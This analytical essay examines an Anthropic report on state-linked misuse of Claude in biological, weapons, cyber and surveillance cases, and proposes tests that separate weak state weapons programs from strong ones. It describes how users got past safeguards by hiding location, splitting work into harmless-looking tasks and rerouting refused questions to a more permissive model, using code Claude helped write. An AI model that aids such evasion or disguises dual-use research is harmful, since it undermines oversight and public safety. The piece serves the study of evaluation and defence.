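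Anthropic's classifiers blocked every exchange that the company linked to the original request. But the research continued, and Claude later helped edit documents about its results, which described the changes to the virus as losses of function rather than gains. Anthropic took these documents as a sign that the project had progressed beyond a funding proposal. Klein told Volz that the company does not know whether anyone meant to turn the research into a weapon.

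In the influenza case, the user exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic thinks the research plan was at a very early stage, yet it also cites the case as evidence of active laboratory programs that develop the materials for more dangerous viruses. The second claim depends partly on labels in genetic data, which suggested that the researchers had access to virus samples. Influenza laboratories normally have such samples, so the labels establish that the group had a real laboratory but not what it intended to do there.

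The orthopoxvirus user got the fastest result, an entire grant application that Claude Opus 5 drafted in about an hour. It included the central hypothesis, the experimental design and plans for what to do if the experiments failed. This is more than clerical help, although drafting an application is much easier than doing the research. The classifiers allowed the request because its stated aim was to weaken the virus by removing a gene that helps it evade the immune system. Anthropic points out that the same knowledge could help someone strengthen a virus.

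The venom researcher said the aim was to develop painkillers and antidepressants, but the collection also included toxins that cause paralysis. Export controls cover the toxins that the harmful compounds derive from. The researcher in the toxin case described mostly medical goals but asked Claude to keep the identities of a bacterial toxin and viral proteins vague in quarterly reports to a national program. The classifiers mostly let both projects through because Anthropic had designed them to keep novices from making known weapons, and these researchers were trained scientists working on new molecules.

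Two outside specialists who reviewed Anthropic's report before publication took a more pessimistic view than the company did. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defence, told Volz that the cases were "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using advanced AI. Susan Monarez, a former director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, saw real evidence that bad actors were secretly using AI to improve their chances of making dangerous pathogens.

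Anthropic thinks the cases show that state actors of concern are carrying out significant dual-use research and routinely getting around its controls. It does not regard the cases as evidence that Claude is about to contribute to a biological attack.

The published facts support Anthropic's wording better than Weber's. A scientist in a country where Claude is unavailable has to hide their location to use it even for ordinary research, so a disguised connection is weak evidence of a weapons program. Vague progress reports are more suspicious, especially when the researcher asks for them to be vague, but governments also keep some commercial and defensive research secret.

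Weber told Volz that Russia, China and North Korea continue to develop biological weapons, but Anthropic did not link any of the five cases to those countries. Outsiders don't know which countries were involved, or whether the research served a weapons program at all, so they can't sort the cases into advanced and struggling programs. A military virology institute, for example, could belong to a superpower or to a government that has never made a working weapon.

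### How users avoided the controls

Most users in the weapons and biological cases hid their location or used false identities, resellers or several accounts. Some also hid the purpose of a request or spread the work over separate conversations, so no single exchange revealed the whole project. The Yemeni group did both, and the safeguards blocked many but not all of its requests.

In one of the report's cyber cases, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user, but the safeguards were less consistent when the user divided the work into smaller, harmless-looking tasks. Ten requests from one person are far too few to estimate how well the safeguards work in general.

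The chikungunya request came through the platform that returned within days of its ban and sent refused questions to a more permissive model. Claude wrote much of the rerouting code because the developer had described it as a way to reduce unnecessary refusals.

Procurement is particularly difficult to detect. Price requests, tenders and supplier searches look ordinary individually, and only the pattern across the account revealed the Russian buyer's aims. Anthropic has since launched classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development, but a filter that examines single requests would still have trouble identifying a routine email asking for a quotation.

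### State hackers and a state surveillance system

Anthropic's boldest claim is about hacking, where it says AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between well-resourced, state-sponsored operations and individual operators. CyberScoop goes a little further, reporting that AI has removed the skill advantage that state hackers once had over lone criminals. Both compare states with individuals, so neither directly addresses the gap between strong and weak states.

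The cases show that small teams can now run large operations. One French-speaking activist used Claude to attack European political parties, media organisations and think tanks, and took about 140,000 records from one campaign platform. In China, a group that included two undergraduates targeted roughly 50 organisations. One of its automated research processes found more than a dozen possible new software vulnerabilities in a month.

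The undergraduates already had some technical background, however. They studied in a computing school, and one had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. Their group scanned targets in several countries but limited its hands-on break-ins to victims inside China. The Russian state-linked group in the same report was more advanced. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and built a system in which AI agents rebuilt its malware whenever security products detected it. The strongest actors are using AI too, so individuals may be catching up with them but still be behind.

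Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It found that orchestration, which means organising AI systems to carry out an operation together, now distinguishes high-risk users from low-risk ones better than technical skill does. The Yemeni group did something similar when it assigned different jobs to different copies of Claude. Managing AI this way is probably much easier to learn than running a weapons program, because it doesn't involve staff who compete for promotion or hide bad news from ministers.

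Hacking is an imperfect comparison for weapons development because a hacker can quickly retry a failed attack and needs no scarce material such as enriched uranium.

Anthropic also found an Iran-linked user who had Claude help build a system that turned public data on US naval ships and personnel in the region into targeting handbooks. This use of AI would help a country aim the weapons it already has, even if it didn't help the country develop new ones.

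The surveillance case from Mali is closer to a weak state program. Anthropic found one Claude subscriber, probably an independent consultant, building a national surveillance system for the country's intelligence service. The system covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three mobile networks and can produce an intelligence profile of anyone from a phone number. Anthropic describes Claude as the project's main engineering workforce. The finished system runs on local computers with its own AI model, so banning the consultant did not shut it down.

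Mali's intelligence service could obtain data from the phone networks, and a consultant using Claude supplied software that might otherwise have required a team. But governments can also buy surveillance systems from companies, so Claude may only have made the system cheaper or easier to keep secret.

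## How thresholds and tests could separate weak from strong programs

A company could set a threshold for struggling state weapons programs by committing to strengthen its protections once a model gives a funded team of trained staff with no weapons experience a much better chance of making a weapon that other governments already have. Most current thresholds miss this case because they cover beginners making existing weapons or experts making new ones.

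The extra threshold would be worth having only if it changed a decision. It would add little to what a company's models refuse, since safeguards against novices already block the basic questions. But it could change how much production troubleshooting the classifiers cover, how well the company protects its weights from theft by states, and what it reports to governments. It could matter most to a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights, since that decision can't be reversed.

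### Features that divide the state tier

Five features of a weapons program are more informative than its size and budget, which are poor guides to how much technical advice would add. The table applies the five features to the nuclear programs of Libya and North Korea in 2000, when both countries were dealing with A. Q. Khan's network and neither had tested a bomb.

| Feature | What a tester would ask | Libya, 2000 | North Korea, 2000 |
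|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | How many staff can judge and use technical advice? | Very few, with a long reliance on foreigners | Engineers with decades of practice |
| Production experience | Has the team run a plant reliably? | No working enrichment | Years of reactor and plutonium work |
| Access to materials | Does it have the scarce material, or a way to make it? | No supply of its own | Some plutonium, amount uncertain |
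| Foreign help | What do outsiders supply, and could they stop? | Almost everything | Centrifuge technology that its engineers could learn to copy |
| Exposure to inspection | How much of the work must it hide? | Foreign agencies knew about its purchases | Inspectors watched its frozen plutonium site, but the centrifuge work was secret |

Good technical advice would probably have helped North Korea much more than Libya. North Korea had material and engineers but still had to make a weapon work, and its first test fizzled. Libya lacked people who could keep centrifuges running, and even a good explanation from a model would not have supplied them. A company that treats all states as one group would rate the two programs the same.

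The comparison benefits from hindsight. In 2000, American agencies already judged that North Korea had one or two working bombs. A tester who relied on that judgment would have wrongly called its program advanced and might not have studied it, even though it was the program with more to gain.

A tester would do better to describe the whole program and ask where its work has stopped than to add up scores for the five features, because some of the features have opposing effects. A program with more specialists can do more with a model's answers but needs fewer of them. Foreign help can make a model redundant until the supplier leaves. Inspections slow a program down, but they also make it more valuable to replace a visible test with a simulation.

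### Four ways to measure a program's gain

Different tests can lead to different conclusions about the same model. In the planning trial of Claude Opus 4, participants with the model scored 2.53 times as high as those without it, which was below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8 times. But specialists from Deloitte who questioned the model over three days found that it substantially increased risk in parts of the path to a biological weapon, although it also made errors that would stop many attackers. Anthropic applied its stronger protections because it was no longer comfortable ruling out the need for them.

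For a struggling program, a company could measure the time a model saves, the failed steps it helps fix, the specialists it replaces or its effect on the overall chance of success. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program expects to need ten years and must pass four stages, with chances of 90%, 80%, 20% and 50%. Its overall chance of success is about 7%. The program is stuck at the third stage, production. If a model takes one year off the schedule and raises the chance of passing production to 50%, the overall chance rises to 18%.

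| Measure | Result | Invented threshold | Does the model cross it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time saved | 1 year in 10 | A quarter of the schedule | No |
| Failed steps rescued | 30 of every 80 production failures | One in four | Yes |
| Specialists replaced | Answers many of a specialist's questions but cannot take over the job | One specialist fully replaced | No |
| Chance of success, as a ratio | 2.5 times | Double | Yes |
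| Chance of success, in percentage points | About 11 points | 20 points | No |

The conclusion here reverses depending on whether gains are measured as a ratio or in percentage points. A ratio makes gains look large when a program starts with almost no chance of success, so a company should report both figures.

Each measure also has a weakness. Measuring time saved is of little use for programs that would never have finished without AI help. A test of specialists replaced, the standard Anthropic now uses for novel weapons, can miss a model that solves the one problem holding a team back. Testers can't observe the chance of success directly, so they have to estimate it for each stage and multiply the estimates.

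The most practical measure to start with would be how often a model helps a team rescue a failed step. Testers could give trained teams a harmless production process with a hidden fault, along with records of earlier failed runs, and compare how many teams find the fault with and without a model. This would also test a model's ability to respond to a failure, which a manual lacks.

The trial would be expensive. Testers would need about 39 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 50% at the usual level of statistical significance. With three scientists per team, that is 234 people, about one and a half times as many as in Hong and colleagues' trial, and their time would cost more than beginners' time. A company about to publish the weights of a very capable model could reasonably pay for this, or share the cost with competitors. For a hosted model, a cheaper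 set of written questions would be a sensible first step.

Anthropic wrote in February that, for known biological weapons, it reserved its more expensive trials for models below the frontier, where it had to decide whether lighter protections would be enough. It gives its strongest models the stronger protections anyway. This saves money on a decision about novices, but it leaves little evidence of how much the strongest models would help a trained team make a known weapon. The virus trial of Claude Opus 4.6 did involve trained scientists, but it tested them on paper and had no comparison group working without a model.

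### The biothreat benchmark

A benchmark, or fixed set of test questions, costs much less than a trial. Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues designed one for bacterial weapons that accounts for differences between attackers (*Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, 2025). They work for two consultancies, Frontier Design Group and Nemesys Insights, the latter of which was involved in the Amazon study.

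The researchers divided an attack into nine categories, from the decision to use a biological weapon to avoiding discovery, and then into 27 elements. Ten specialists identified 117 tasks within these elements and noted whether each was essential and how much they thought a language model could help with it. Seven specialists and eight people with little or no technical background in biology then wrote 2,991 questions that an attacker might ask. After removing duplicates and questions that were unclear, too general or easy to answer without AI, the researchers had 1,361 left.

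Ackerman and colleagues argue that earlier benchmarks overlooked how much attackers differ. A small extremist cell would ask basic questions, and the danger would be that a model helped it get any weapon at all. A state would start with far more knowledge, so the danger would be that a model helped it produce weapons on an industrial scale or develop new agents. Ackerman and colleagues still consider low-skill attackers essential to any assessment, because they are more likely to attempt an attack, stand to gain more from a model, and can cause substantial harm.

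The benchmark is more relevant to programs stuck on an old agent because it includes large-scale production. Production and weaponisation make up 381 of its questions, or 28%, and a tester interested in stalled programs could score these separately.

Ackerman and colleagues give an example of why separate scores matter. One model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, spread evenly over ten groups. Another answers 50 correctly, but all in five of the groups, so it is useless in the other five. For a program that has everything except production, a model that is excellent only at production could be more dangerous than one whose correct answers are spread evenly.

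However, the benchmark leaves out the middle of the range. Its two examples are a capable state and a small cell, and the people who wrote its questions were either specialists or outsiders to biology. As far as the researchers know, none of them had ever developed or planned a biological attack. Nobody represented a trained team that has failed at the same step for three years. The researchers planned a later role-playing exercise with participants of different abilities, which could help if some of them played such a team.

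Ackerman and colleagues want their benchmark to keep only questions that people cannot easily answer with ordinary search tools. That baseline suits a lone attacker better than a government. The benchmark does not yet cover automated laboratories or specialised biological AI tools, and single questions cannot capture months of troubleshooting.

### What companies cannot test alone

A company can hire biologists to test its model, but it cannot legally collect nuclear weapons secrets to check whether the model contains them. Since April 2024, Anthropic has worked on this problem with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. NNSA's Wendin Smith told Axios that the agency's expertise made it "uniquely situated" for such tests (*Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, 2024).

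NNSA staff spent a year probing Claude in a secure environment. They then gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. NNSA prepared the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to use it, and they built a classifier from it. In a test on hundreds of artificial prompts, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones.

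The classifier's overall accuracy on the same test was 96.2%, which implies that almost three-quarters of the prompts were harmful. In real use nearly all conversations are harmless, so even a tiny false-positive rate would produce many false alarms. The classifier later flagged some discussions of news from the Middle East, though a second system that reviewed several conversations together correctly identified them as harmless.

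The method for sharing secrets may be more useful than the classifier for assessing struggling programs. Intelligence agencies could describe typical stalled programs, without naming a country, in a form that company testers could see. That would help Anthropic, which acknowledged in February that it had not yet developed detailed threat models of which kinds of AI help would matter most for novel weapons.

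Such partnerships depend on political goodwill. In early 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to drop limits on military uses of Claude. Salem (2026) reported in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that by 6 March the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic. The dispute put the nuclear-risk testing in doubt, even though it had nothing to do with whether Claude could help a foreign weapons program.

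CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by its parent, the US standards institute NIST. By that time it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often give the center models with reduced or no safeguards, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings with experts from other agencies. CAISI is the most obvious place for a test of state programs, because government experts could compare a model's answers with secret evidence about real programs.

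The center would need more support to do this. The government has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In November 2026 it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute, which on money alone is better placed to run a long trial with trained teams.

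CAISSI's recent public work on chemistry concerns beginners. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 questions that the center developed with Scale AI. A Scale researcher said they wanted to know how much a novice could gain. Models answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached roughly 67%. Models usually answered even when they identified a question as having possible harmful uses.

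A separate White House effort covers hacking but not chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. In Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump told agencies to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. Developers may voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Officials finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it when CBS News reported on it in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

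### Objections to finer tiers

Critics could fairly say that finer tiers offer false precision. The Frontier Model Forum notes that risk estimates for advanced AI are mostly qualitative, and that the numbers often come from experts because there is little historical data. Scoring Iran or North Korea from one to ten on five features would make guesses look like measurements. A company can instead test its model against two or three imaginary programs, such as one with good staff and a production fault, and report a range. Finding that the model helps greatly would be useful even if nobody can say which government fits the description.

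Secrecy is harder to deal with. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the executive order for letting the director of the National Security Agency both set the classified cyber standard and decide which models meet it. Because the standard is classified, no outsider can catch a mistake. A threshold for state programs would have the same weakness, and it would rely partly on intelligence of a kind that has been badly wrong before.

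The federation proposes that federally funded research centers check the assessments. These centers already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The proposal concerns cyber tests but would suit weapons tests too. The checks would take extra time, and the public would still have to trust people whose evidence it cannot see.

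A detailed test could also become a guide for the programs it describes. Ackerman and colleagues withheld their list of 117 tasks because it might serve as a "blueprint" for an attack, and they removed details from four of the nine categories. Weak programs could learn what to ask from a published list of the problems on which AI helps them most. If the list named countries, they could also learn what foreign intelligence knew about them. Testers can reduce this danger by publishing the verdict and the general method and sharing the tasks only with vetted reviewers, but this makes the secrecy problem worse.

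Scientists in suspected countries could suffer the most. Suppose 10,000 scientists in one country use a model and 50 of them work for a weapons program. A screen that catches 90% of those 50 and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 45 weapons workers and about 100 innocent people. Public suspicion can also harm scientists. A headline such as CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026) links researchers to possible weapons work, although Anthropic did not claim that the scientists in its cases meant harm.

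A company that bases its threshold on what a model can do does not have to treat users differently by nationality. It can restrict the same production questions in every country and look for patterns over months, such as users who hide their identities and repeatedly work on a controlled substance. It should also have a person review each case before banning anyone, and give scientists a way to appeal. Some civilian researchers would still lose access, especially those whose governments run weapons work and public health research in the same institute.
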